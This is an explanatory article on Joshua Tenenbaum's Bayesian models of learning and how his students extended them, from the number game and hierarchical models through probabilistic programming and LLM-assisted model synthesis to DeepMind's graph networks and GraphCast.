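# Joshua Tenenbaum's influence on AI and cognitive science through his students and postdocs

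## What did Tenenbaum teach, and whom did he train?

Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He builds mathematical models of how people learn and reason, tests them against the judgments of adults and children, and uses them to design artificial intelligence (AI). He finished his doctorate at MIT and began teaching at Stanford University in 1999, then returned to MIT in 2002, according to the MacArthur Foundation's 2019 profile, *Joshua Tenenbaum*. The foundation awarded him a fellowship that year. The British Academy's *Dr Joshua Tenenbaum FBA* lists his current title as Whitehead Professor of Computational Cognitive Science.

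He has also trained many people. The page *Joshua Tenenbaum* from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), a research centre at MIT, alone lists nearly forty advisees, including doctoral students, postdocs and research staff. Several people from his group now hold senior university posts, and some have worked for AI companies. His influence on their ideas is harder to establish than their time in his laboratory, since a student can spend five years with an adviser and get the decisive idea from somebody else. Tenenbaum had worked out the central idea of his own work before most of them arrived.

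### Learning from a few examples

A child who hears the word "dog" a few times, each time with a dog in view, soon applies it correctly to dogs she has never met. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, a textbook chapter that summarises Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis, points out that parents say "look at the cute dog!" but hardly ever point at something and say that it is not a dog. So the child learns the word from a few positive examples alone, even though they fit many meanings, such as this one animal, all dogs, or anything with four legs. In the late 1990s Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, described this kind of learning as routine for people and rare for computers.

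His answer was Bayesian inference, which means updating the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence. Write h for a hypothesis about the concept and X for the examples. Bayes' rule then reads:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ [P(X | h′) × P(h′)]

P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing any examples. P(X | h), the likelihood, is the probability of getting exactly these examples if the hypothesis is true. The sum underneath runs over every hypothesis h′ the learner considers and only makes the results add up to one. P(h | X), the posterior, is the probability the learner should give the hypothesis after seeing the examples.

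Tenenbaum's contribution was to specify the hypotheses and how examples bear on them, not the rule itself. He worked this out on a toy problem called the number game. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, he asked people to imagine a short computer program that accepts some of the numbers up to 100 and rejects the others. They saw a few numbers that the program accepts and had to judge which others it would accept.

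Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Powers of two come to mind immediately, although the even numbers and the numbers under 80 also fit. Bayes' rule explains the preference if the learner assumes that the examples were picked at random from the concept. There are 50 even numbers, so under "even numbers" each example had a probability of 1/50, and the four together (1/50)^4. There are only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, leaving out 1), so under "powers of two" the four together had a probability of (1/6)^4. With equal priors, "powers of two" is favored over "even numbers" by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. After the single example 16, it is favored by only 50/6, or about 8 to 1.

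Tenenbaum named this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones become more probable relative to larger ones, and their advantage multiplies with each new example. The principle quantifies the sense that a pattern is too neat to be chance. If the concept were the even numbers, four random picks would all be powers of two only about twice in ten thousand tries.

However, the likelihood alone does not explain people's guesses. The concept "powers of two except 4 and 32" contains just the four numbers in the examples, so the size principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)^4, or about 5 to 1. Yet people do not guess it. Tenenbaum's model excludes it through the prior, because he left such contrived sets off the list of hypotheses.

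The learner predicts whether another number belongs to the concept by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. Tenenbaum used this step to address a dispute in psychology over whether people generalise by rules or by similarity to remembered examples. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one hypothesis holds nearly all the probability, so the predictions look rule-based. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple rule applies, and the best candidates are ranges of almost the same size. With equal priors, "16 to 23" is only (10/8)^4 times as probable as "15 to 24", a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The probability stays spread over many overlapping ranges, so the predictions tail off gradually with distance from the examples, much as judgments of similarity do.

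Eight people each rated how likely 30 test numbers were to belong to the concept. After one example, their ratings varied fairly little from number to number. When that example was 16, they rated 8 somewhat likelier than 9, and 17 likelier than 87. After seeing the four powers of two, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that picks the smallest hypothesis that fits.

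Eight people is a small sample, and Tenenbaum chose the 5,083 hypotheses and two adjustable settings for the priors himself, so the fit is less impressive than the figure alone suggests. But the same approach did even better outside arithmetic, where it accounted for 98% of the variation. When people saw one toy animal with an invented name such as "blicket", they generalised by similarity. After seeing three dalmatians with the name, they took it to mean dalmatians, and after three dogs of different breeds, they took it to mean dogs. *Word learning as Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Xu, 2000) developed this case further.

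In *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, the thesis behind these papers, Tenenbaum (1999) observed that four positive examples let people settle on one concept out of a billion billion billion logical possibilities. The theory looked like an answer to the problem of learning from little data because it explained how people could do this without negative examples or long training. A method that only checks whether each hypothesis fits would rate "even numbers" and "powers of two" the same after four examples as after one. The Bayesian learner also takes into account that the examples are a sample, so it learns much more from each one.

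But that speed comes from the hypotheses and their priors, and in the number game the experimenter had supplied both. Tenenbaum's students have devoted much of their work to studying where people get theirs.

### The lineage

Charles Kemp wrote his thesis, *The acquisition of inductive constraints* (2008), under Tenenbaum's supervision. One of its starting points is the "No Free Lunch" theorem: averaged over all conceivable problems, no learning method does better than random guessing. A learner that succeeds must therefore bring some constraints to the task. Kemp argued that people can learn many of these constraints too. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, upper-level hypotheses set the priors for lower-level ones, and experience with many particular cases changes the upper levels. A child who has learned a few names for objects can infer that such names generally go with shape, and can then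 learn much about the meaning of a new name from a single example. Another of Kemp's models determines whether a tree, a chain or a ring best describes the relations among a set of things.

Other doctoral students applied the framework to different subjects. *Natively probabilistic computation* (Mansinghka, 2009) presents probabilistic versions of logic circuits and of the programming language Lisp. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) models how people work out what others believe and want. *On the Nature and Origin of Intuitive Theories* (Ullman, 2015) examines the everyday understanding of physics and psychology that makes up much of common sense. Tenenbaum advised all three theses. He co-supervised a fourth, Stuhlmüller's *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, with Noah Goodman, who had come to his group as a postdoc.

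The table below also draws on the CVs of Griffiths (*Curriculum Vitae*), Goodman (*Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman*) and Lake (2025). The other current posts come from Stanford University's *Noah Goodman*, the University of Melbourne's *Prof Charles Kemp* and MIT's *Vikash Mansinghka*. Peter Battaglia's dates are less certain than the rest because they come from Neurotree's *Peter W. Battaglia, PhD*, an entry in a family tree of scientists that users edit. For Julian Jara-Ettinger and Tan Zhi-Xuan, the table lists papers each wrote with Tenenbaum, which neither prove nor rule out that he supervised them.

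| Person, with present post where documented | Role and years | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Griffiths, professor at Princeton | Stanford doctoral student (PhD 2005), exchange scholar at MIT 2002–2004 | How people infer causes and judge coincidences |
| Charles Kemp, professor at Melbourne | Doctoral student, thesis 2008 | Learning the constraints that guide learning |
| Noah Goodman, professor at Stanford | MIT postdoc 2005–2008, research scientist 2008–2010 | Concepts in a probabilistic language of thought |
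| Vikash Mansinghka, principal research scientist at MIT | Doctoral student, thesis 2009 | Computing with probability built in |
| Peter Battaglia | Postdoc 2008–2011; also listed as research scientist | Intuitive physics as mental simulation |
| Chris Baker | Doctoral student, thesis 2012 | Reading goals and beliefs from actions |
| Brenden Lake, associate professor at Princeton | Doctoral student 2009–2014 | Learning a concept from one example by program induction |
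| Tomer Ullman | Doctoral student, thesis 2015 | Intuitive theories of objects and people |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Doctoral student, joint supervision with Goodman | Probabilistic programs as models of thought |
| Julian Jara-Ettinger | Co-author, including papers of 2016 and 2017 | People expect others to weigh rewards against costs |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner | Postdoc; joint papers in 2019 and 2020 | Models of moral judgment and cooperation |
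| Kevin Ellis | Graduate student; joint papers in 2019 and 2020 | Learning by writing and testing programs |
| Tan Zhi-Xuan | Co-author, including papers of 2024 and 2025 | Inferring the goals of people who plan imperfectly |

The evidence for influence is stronger in some rows than in others. Kemp's is very direct, since Kemp credits collaboration with Tenenbaum for most of the ideas in the thesis. But Kemp also writes that Griffiths's intellectual style shaped Kemp's thinking, and thanks Goodman for sharpening it on philosophical questions, so members of the group evidently influenced one another too. Griffiths's exchange years at MIT began in 2002, the year Tenenbaum moved there, and the two had already published together in 2001. Lake arrived with different training, having written a master's thesis at Stanford under James McClelland, a psychologist who studies neural network models of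 the mind.

Some of these people have also worked in industry. Lake worked part-time at Meta AI from 2018 to 2022. In April 2025, Goodman was both a Stanford professor and a research engineer at Google DeepMind, according to SCAI's *Noah Goodman* (2025). He is also one of the five founders of the AI company humans&, according to eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*.

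### Tenenbaum's own account, and the argument over scaling

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes three phases in twenty-five years of this research. In the first, from the late 1990s, researchers built Bayesian models of one mental ability after another. The standard review of that work is *Bayesian Models of Cognition: Reverse Engineering the Mind* (2024), a book by Griffiths, the cognitive scientist Nick Chater and Tenenbaum, with contributions from many students and colleagues. It presents the mind as a general-purpose system for modelling the world rationally, and covers research ranging from causal reasoning and language to intuitive physics and moral judgment. In the second phase, from about 2015, better tools for probabilistic programs, which are computer code with random choices in it, made much richer models practical.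 In the third, researchers join those programs to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots. The LLM translates words into a small probabilistic program, which does the reasoning.

By Tenenbaum's account in the essay, some of the programme's newest ideas came from his students. He credits Lio Wong and Tyler Brooke-Wilson with originating the two main ideas of the third phase in their doctoral work, and names Katherine Collins as a co-leader of much of the research. He lists Goodman, Mansinghka and Zhi-Xuan among the other contributors, and credits Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick with a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall.

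In the essay, Tenenbaum also argues against relying on what he calls the scaling thesis, the view that a simple learning mechanism will develop world models, reasoning and social understanding if it gets enough data and computing power. He points to the mouse, which has a brain about a thousand times smaller than a human one, no language and no vast store of training data, but still finds its way around new places and learns quickly from what happens there. He concludes that in brains the capacity to model the world comes first, and that in people language then greatly extends it. On this view, a system that starts from patterns in text should have uneven abilities. One of his examples is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had a perfect score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, in December 2025, but got less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. He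 also cites a January 2025 experiment by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which LLMs with vision could name the colours of the blocks in a stack but did poorly at matching people's judgments of whether it would stand.

Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars". The case for it is strong, and some of the evidence is in the essay's own figures. OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model he mentions for failing at tic-tac-toe, already matched the top 0.1% of American students on the AIME, and a year later its successor made no mistakes. By late 2026, AI systems had produced computer-checkable proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The failures of 2024 and 2025 were not signs of a fixed limit on reasoning. Supporters of scaling can add that it has produced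 systems with a very wide range of abilities, whereas Tenenbaum concedes that his own approach is "not nearly as far along" and that human scientists still wrote at least part of the code in each of its successful models of a particular domain.

These results bear less on his claim about human-like intelligence. According to the essay, a system may be superhuman at hard problems and still stumble on easy ones, and proving a famous conjecture does not show that a system learned the way a child does, or from as little data. That may not matter much to someone who wants a capable machine, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand the mind, and Tenenbaum wants both. Schmidt Sciences' *Josh Tenenbaum* describes his current project as aiming for AI that is as broadly useful as today's LLMs but easier to understand and able to learn new concepts from very little data. He already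 relies on the products of scaling. His group's prototypes use LLMs trained on code, and he expects coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to help cut the time needed to program a Bayesian model from weeks to a day or less.

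## How did his students turn learning into writing programs?

Tenenbaum wrote the hypotheses and priors for the number game himself. His students built models that learn their priors from earlier problems. In their later models, each hypothesis is a small computer program, and learning a concept means finding or writing the code for it.

### Learning the prior

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each holds a single colour, black in some and white in others. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. That marble alone would be weak evidence about the rest of the bag, but after seeing the earlier bags she can be fairly sure the others in it are black too. She has learned that bags are uniform in colour, and this belief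 narrows the hypotheses about any new bag. Goodman called such a belief an overhypothesis.

A hierarchical Bayesian model quantifies this inference. At the lower level, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles. At the upper level, β is the overall share of black marbles across bags, and α measures how mixed the bags are. When α is small, each bag is nearly all one colour, and when it is large, every bag resembles the overall mix. If the first marble from a new bag is black, the probability that the next is black is (αβ + 1)/(α + 1). This is about 95% if half of all marbles are black and α is 0.1, but about 32% if a quarter are black and α is 10. The model infers α and β from the earlier bags by Bayes' rule. If both were fixed in advance, even twenty earlier bags would not change its predictions for the next one.

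People make the same distinction. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They estimated that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but that a much smaller share was obese. Kemp and colleagues' model did the same after training on 20 invented tribes, each uniform in skin colour and mixed in weight. Because the training data was invented, the result shows that people could learn this overhypothesis from experience, but not whether Nisbett's participants had done so. The model also needs a prior on α and β, which Kemp and colleagues set by hand. They hoped to keep adding levels until the knowledge at the top was simple enough to be plausibly innate.

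In *The discovery of structural form*, published in 2008, Kemp and Tenenbaum applied this method to the shape of a whole subject. Biologists arrange species in a tree, while political commentators place judges on a line from left to right. Most statistical methods make the researcher choose the shape first. Kemp and Tenenbaum's model compares forms F, such as trees, rings and lines, along with every specific structure S of each form, by how well they account for the data D:

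P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

P(D | S) is high when neighbours in the structure have similar features. P(S | F) is higher for structures with fewer nodes. It also favours simple forms, for the same reason that the size principle favours small concepts. Four objects can be arranged in 12 lines, counting a line and its reverse as one. A grid can consist of a single row, so the possible grids are those 12 lines plus three two-by-two squares, or 15 in all. If each form divides its probability evenly, a particular line has a probability of 1/12 under the line form but only 1/15 under the grid form. The grid form is therefore more probable only if a square fits the data clearly better than a line does.

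*Induction as model selection* (Holyoak, 2008), a commentary on the paper, reports that the model found a tree for animals, a line for the votes of US Supreme Court justices and separate cliques for friendships among prisoners. When the model had data on only a few features of the animals, it grouped them into unconnected clusters, but it switched to a tree when it had more. Holyoak noted that children's word meanings appear to develop along similar lines. But he asked in whose mind, if any, these structures exist. The model found a dominance order in a troop of monkeys, and it is doubtful that the monkeys have any such order in mind.

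Another weakness was that the researchers had supplied the list of possible forms. In *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) kept Kemp's Bayesian scoring but removed the list, and with it most of the built-in knowledge. Their model allows any pattern of links between groups of objects, but each link lowers the prior by a factor of about 400, so the model keeps a link only if it makes the data at least that much more probable. From 102 features of 33 animals, the model recovered something close to the biological tree. It also added links between branches, which a strict tree forbids, even though everyday reasoning about animals often depends on similarities such as a shared habitat.

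### Hypotheses as programs

A computer program describes how a hand draws a letter or how rain wets grass better than a diagram of links does. *How to grow a mind*, a 2011 review by Griffiths, Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, treats learning as inference over many kinds of structure beyond such diagrams. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues had already presented *Church* (2008), a programming language named after the logician Alonzo Church, for writing generative models, which are descriptions of how data come about. Previously, researchers had usually described each model in a mixture of English and mathematics, then written the inference code by hand. In Church they write only the model, and general-purpose routines do the inference.

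One of the paper's examples concerns wet grass. Simplified, and with invented numbers, it looks like this:

```
rain      = flip(0.3)      # true 30% of the time
sprinkler = flip(0.5)      # true 50% of the time
wet       = rain or sprinkler

query:  rain
given:  wet
```

The first three lines simulate days. In 1,000 runs, rain falls on about 300 days and the grass is wet on about 650. The last two lines condition on evidence, which amounts to discarding every run in which the grass stayed dry. Rain fell in 300 of the remaining 650 runs, so its probability rises from 30% to 46%. If the sprinkler was also on, about 500 runs fit both facts, with rain in 150 of them. The probability of rain falls back to 30% because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. This reasoning is not written into any line of the program but follows from the model and the evidence.

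Church also has a command that makes the computer draw a random value once and remember it, so repeated calls to a remembered coin flip always give the same result. A program can use this command to represent an athlete whose strength is unknown but stays the same from match to match. Because a query is ordinary code, one query can contain another, which lets a program make inferences about a person's reasoning.

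Discarding runs that don't fit the evidence can be slow. If only one run in a million fits, the computer wastes almost all its work. Church has cleverer sampling methods, but *Venture* (2014), which describes a later system from Mansinghka's group, still ranks it as the most extreme of these languages in giving up efficiency for expressiveness. The later system added a way for programmers to specify their own inference strategies for a model, an idea the group developed further in Gen, released in 2019. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *New AI programming language goes beyond deep learning* describes a short Gen program that infers the three-dimensional pose of a human body by combining computer graphics, a neural network and probabilistic simulation.

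Becker, Huot and colleagues, with Mansinghka as last author, moved the approach onto graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (2026). Their system, GenJAX, makes and checks many guesses at once. In one test, the running time hardly changed as the number of guesses grew, until the chip ran short of capacity. Another program worked out a simulated robot's position from its distance sensors within milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Mansinghka's work has therefore made inference much faster, but a person still usually writes the model.

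### Finding a program from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in *Science* in 2015, describes a model that treats each handwritten character as a short program for drawing it. The study used 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. Each program sets the number of strokes, builds each stroke from smaller pen movements and specifies how the strokes join, for instance that one starts halfway along another. Each run produces a slightly different copy because the pen's path varies at random. The model learned its priors from 30 alphabets, including which movements are common and how strokes usually connect. When it gets an image of a new character, it searches for the drawing programs that best explain the image.

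In the main test, people and machines saw one copy of an unfamiliar character and had to find another copy of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People made errors on 4.5% of trials, the program on 3.3%, a standard image-recognition network on 13.5%, and a network designed for comparing pairs of images on 8.0%. The program could also draw new copies of a character, and judges who tried to tell its copies from people's were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

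The comparison favoured the program because its designers had built in the fact that people make characters with pen strokes and had trained it on recordings of people drawing, whereas the networks learned from images alone. Neural networks soon caught up on recognition. In 2017 a network that compares two images by switching back and forth between them reached an error rate of 1.5%, using more training data. The 2015 result is therefore no longer evidence that networks cannot learn to recognise a character from one example. Lake and colleagues aimed more broadly to build a single model that could recognise characters, take them apart and invent new ones.

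Ellis, another of Tenenbaum's doctoral students, wanted the learner to acquire its own building blocks. DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong, Tenenbaum and others published in 2021, starts with a small set of basic commands and a batch of problems, and alternates between waking and sleeping. While awake, it searches for programs that solve the problems, using a neural network to choose which commands to try first. Sleep has two parts. During abstraction, the system adds pieces of code that its successful programs share to its library as new commands. During dreaming, it trains the neural network on problems it has solved and on new ones it creates by running random programs from the library. The larger library makes solutions shorter and the better-trained network helps find them sooner, so the system can solve harder problems when it wakes.

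DreamCoder learned to sort lists of numbers by building on commands it had already created. It had a command for finding the largest number in a list, and had used that to build another for finding the nth largest, which made the sorting program short. Written in the original commands, the same program takes 32 function calls, and Ellis and the other researchers estimated that a blind search for it would take more than 10^72 years. LLMs are now more practical programmers than DreamCoder and can write far longer programs from a sentence of English, but they learned from an enormous amount of human-written code. DreamCoder remains interesting as an account of how a learner might build expertise from its own solutions.

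### Could neural networks learn the structure instead?

In 2017 Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and the psychologist Samuel Gershman applied these ideas to AI as a whole in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They argued that a machine should build causal models that explain the world, whereas the successful networks of the time mostly recognised patterns. It should start with some grasp of physical objects and other minds, as infants seem to. It should also make new concepts out of old ones and use past learning to learn faster. In one of their examples, a DeepMind network practised the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional games tester scored after two hours of practice.

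That example is now out of date, since by 2023 a neural network had matched the human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. The main objection to the paper, which did not depend on any one game, came from Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind. In a published reply, they agreed that machines need models of the world but wanted machines to learn those models for themselves, with as little human design as possible. Battaglia, Tenenbaum's former postdoc, co-wrote the reply.

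Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Lake, one of Tenenbaum's own former students. In 2018 he and the linguist Marco Baroni showed that standard networks were bad at recombining what they knew. A network that had learned "walk twice" and then "jump" usually failed at "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a network that could do it. They gave it a long series of small invented languages, each with new meanings for its words, so it had to work out the meanings from a few examples instead of memorising them. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean doing something three times, so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. On new instructions of this kind, 25 people were right 81% of the time and the network 82%. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, although Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in its training. It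 still failed when the answers had to be longer than any in training.

In 2025, Griffiths and his former postdoc Tom McCoy made the link to Bayesian models explicit. They took a Bayesian model that can learn the pattern of a simple artificial language from a few examples, drew thousands of languages from its prior, and trained a neural network to learn each one quickly. This gave the network starting weights that encoded much the same prior. The network learned new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian model did. Unlike that model, it could also learn from millions of words of English, though it did only slightly better on them than an ordinary network.

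These two studies largely concede that a neural network can hold the kind of structure the 2017 paper argued for. They also show how useful an explicit model can be, since people wrote the grammars and the prior that generated the training languages. Researchers still disagree about whether a network can learn such structure from ordinary data, without help from a Bayesian model or a hand-made grammar. LLMs have made this much more plausible, and several of Tenenbaum's students responded by using LLMs in their own systems.

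### Language models as the programmers

Searching for programs had always taken the most computation, and an LLM can often suggest a good one at the first attempt. Ellis's WorldCoder, from 2024, is an agent that explores a simple game while an LLM writes a Python program to predict what each action will do. When a prediction is wrong, the LLM revises the code. The agent uses the program to plan, and it needs far less experience than a network that learns by trial and error. But a single program becomes hard to repair as a game gets more complicated. PoE-World, from Ellis's group in 2025, instead uses many small programs, each covering one rule, such as what happens when a character touches a ladder. The system learns how much weight to give each rule and multiplies their predictions together. From a short demonstration, it could build working models of Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge,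 which had long been difficult for neural networks.

Ellis and Tenenbaum have also returned to the number game. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to propose hypotheses, each written in English and in Python. Short descriptions get a higher prior, and running the code shows how well each hypothesis fits the examples. The system keeps a small set of candidates and revises it whenever a new number arrives. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and stay with it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the exception. Tenenbaum's original model could not explain this, because an ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion in either order. The LLM-based system shows the same order effect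 as people because it may not recover a hypothesis that it dropped early.

The LLM-based learner predicted which of 250 tasks people would find hard, where each task was to work out a rule for transforming lists of numbers. It needed only five proposals for each new example, and fitted people's results far better than an earlier program that searched through as many as 500,000 proposals. Its priors are now partly hidden inside the LLM, which picked them up from human writing. That makes the learner more practical, but less useful for explaining how a child would come by the same priors.

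### A new model for each situation

A Bayesian model of a tug-of-war may have variables for strength and effort, but it cannot include the effect of a pulled shoulder unless somebody has written it in. People deal with such surprises all the time. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed that the mind builds a small model for the situation at hand, using only the knowledge that seems relevant. They call a system that does this a model synthesis architecture.

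In their version, an LLM reads a short story and translates its facts and questions into code. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English (for example, that stronger athletes tend to row faster) and sketches which things depend on which. It uses these notes to write a complete program in WebPPL, a probabilistic language that Goodman and Stuhlmüller developed. At the earlier stages, the LLM produces several candidates, and the system keeps the one that scores best. The computer answers the questions by running the program many times and discarding the runs that contradict the story, as in the wet-grass example.

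The researchers tested the system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants read who had beaten whom, then judged how strong each athlete was, how hard they had tried in a particular match (or, in the biathlon, how well they had shot) and who would win next. They gave five answers to each question to show how unsure they were. In the first experiment, with 78 people, the stories explained how strength and effort affect the result. In the second, 80 participants had to supply that knowledge themselves. For the third, the researchers asked other people to invent details that would change their predictions, such as an energy drink or an injury, and 20 participants judged the new stories.

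In all three experiments, the system's answers matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. The same LLM working alone, with or without written-out reasoning, generally matched people less well. The gap was widest in the third experiment and small in the biathlon. Wong and colleagues noticed that the LLM alone often gave too much weight to surprising results. If a fast runner lost once to a slower one, the LLM might reverse its estimates of both runners despite everything else in the story, whereas the program weighed that one loss against the other results.

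The case for combining the two is weaker than it sounds. The LLM was Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model far behind those of late 2026, and the study tested none of the newer models trained to reason at length. Wong and colleagues expect those models to do better by themselves but also to write better programs, and do not know which effect will be larger. The study also measured how closely a system's judgments match people's, and people may be wrong about the athletes.

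The LLM stayed close to the example programs in its instructions and had trouble inventing ideas they lacked. For example, it could not properly represent that an injury in one match affects only later matches until the researchers gave it a small library of commands for before, during and after. The researchers suggest that future versions should add successful concepts to their own modelling language, as DreamCoder does.

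## Which of these ideas reached AI companies, and in what form?

Several people from Tenenbaum's group took his ideas to AI companies, where the ideas changed a lot. In the best-documented case, work that began with a study of toy blocks led to a weather forecasting system at Google DeepMind. The system still represents the world as parts that affect one another, but neural networks now compute those effects.

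### How people judge a tower of blocks

People can tell at a glance whether a stack of dishes is about to topple. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people judge this by running a rough mental simulation, much as a video game computes how a pile of crates collapses. They called this ability an intuitive physics engine.

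Their model starts from a three-dimensional description of a tower and shifts each block slightly at random, because a person looking at a picture cannot tell exactly where every block is. It then uses ordinary physics software to simulate the tower under gravity, adding a small random push to allow for a breeze or a bump. It repeats this several times with new shifts and pushes. Its answer to "will it fall?" is the average share of blocks that fall. If 0, 4, 6, 0 and 5 blocks fall in five runs with a ten-block tower, the total is 15 out of 50, so the answer is 30%.

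Thirteen people rated 60 such towers on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers removed the randomness, so that the model computed what would really happen, the correlation fell to 0.64. One tower would stand, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any small shift in the blocks would bring it down. People rated it among the least stable of all. Exact physics cannot explain that mistake, but the model with randomness also predicted that the tower would fall.

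The model can use the same simulations to answer other questions. When people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. In the hardest test, they imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would land on the floor. Their answers still had a correlation of almost 0.9 with the model's, even though the scenes had blocks of different shapes and obstacles along the table's edges. Battaglia and his co-authors estimated from the variation in each person's answers that people run only about three to seven simulations per judgment.

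The study's design gave the model some help. The model received the blocks' true positions plus some noise, so it did not have to infer them from an image. Physics software also produced both the towers' correct outcomes and the model's predictions. In *Setting your own homework*, Lampinen (2026) warns that researchers tend to choose experiments that implicitly favour their own theory, using symbolic accounts of cognition as the case study. Block towers are open to that criticism because they suit a physics engine very well.

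In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) trained image-recognition networks on pictures of simulated block towers, and the networks did about as well as people on photographs of real wooden blocks. In reply, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), with Tenenbaum as last author, compared simulation with neural networks in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*. Both predicted people's judgments about equally well, but only the simulations carried over to new situations as people's judgments do. Psychologists still disagree about how much people simulate. According to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, recent experiments suggest that people often rely on a quick, fairly inflexible shortcut instead.

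### From blocks to the weather

Battaglia moved to DeepMind, where he and his colleagues replaced the hand-written physics with rules that a computer could learn. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, represented a scene as a graph, with a node for each object and a link for each relation between two objects. Two small neural networks then do the work of a physics engine:

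effect = f_R(object 1, object 2, relation)

next state of object 2 = f_O(object 2, effect)

When a spring joins two weights, the network f_R predicts the first weight's effect on the second from the positions and speeds of both weights and the stiffness of the spring. The network f_O uses that effect to predict how the second weight will move. If several objects act on the same one, the model adds up their effects first. It produces a simulation by using each prediction as the next starting point.

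The model uses the same two networks for every object and every link, so it can handle scenes of different sizes. Six planets that all attract one another have 30 links, counting each direction separately, and twelve have 132, but the model applies the same f_R to each one. Battaglia and his colleagues trained the model on systems of six bodies and tested it on three and twelve. It could simulate thousands of steps, though it was trained to predict only one step at a time. However, it needed a million training examples from a conventional physics engine, and somebody still had to specify what the objects were.

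Battaglia still held the earlier theory of how people do this. Ullman, Tenenbaum, Battaglia and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2017) argued that representations like those in game engines explain how people make physical judgments so quickly. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) extended the interaction network into a general tool called a graph network. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one explanation to another before it sees the data. The layout of nodes and links provides this bias in a graph network, as the prior does in a Bayesian model.

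This paper, written by 27 people, most of them at DeepMind, is good evidence of Tenenbaum's influence. It cites the block-tower study and several of his other papers to support the view that people understand complicated things as parts and relations. It also quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose 1943 theory of mental models had inspired the block-tower study. Tenenbaum's programme supplied a reason to use neural networks for graphs, but other researchers had been developing these networks since the 2000s, and the 2016 paper credited them.

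Jessica Hamrick did a master's degree at MIT and a doctorate with Griffiths at Berkeley, and was at DeepMind by 2018. That year Hamrick, Kelsey Allen (one of Tenenbaum's doctoral students) and colleagues returned to block towers, and had people and a computer program stabilise them by gluing blocks together. The program used a graph network to choose where to put the glue, and did better than both people and programs without one.

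Graph networks had their largest practical success in weather forecasting. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), with Battaglia as last author, described a system that predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It covers the globe with a grid of about a million points and tracks 227 quantities at each, such as temperature and wind speed at different heights. A neural network gathers this information onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes. The mesh has short links between neighbouring nodes and longer links between distant ones, so information can cross the globe in a few steps. The network then converts the result back to the grid. Repeating the process 40 times gives a ten-day forecast.

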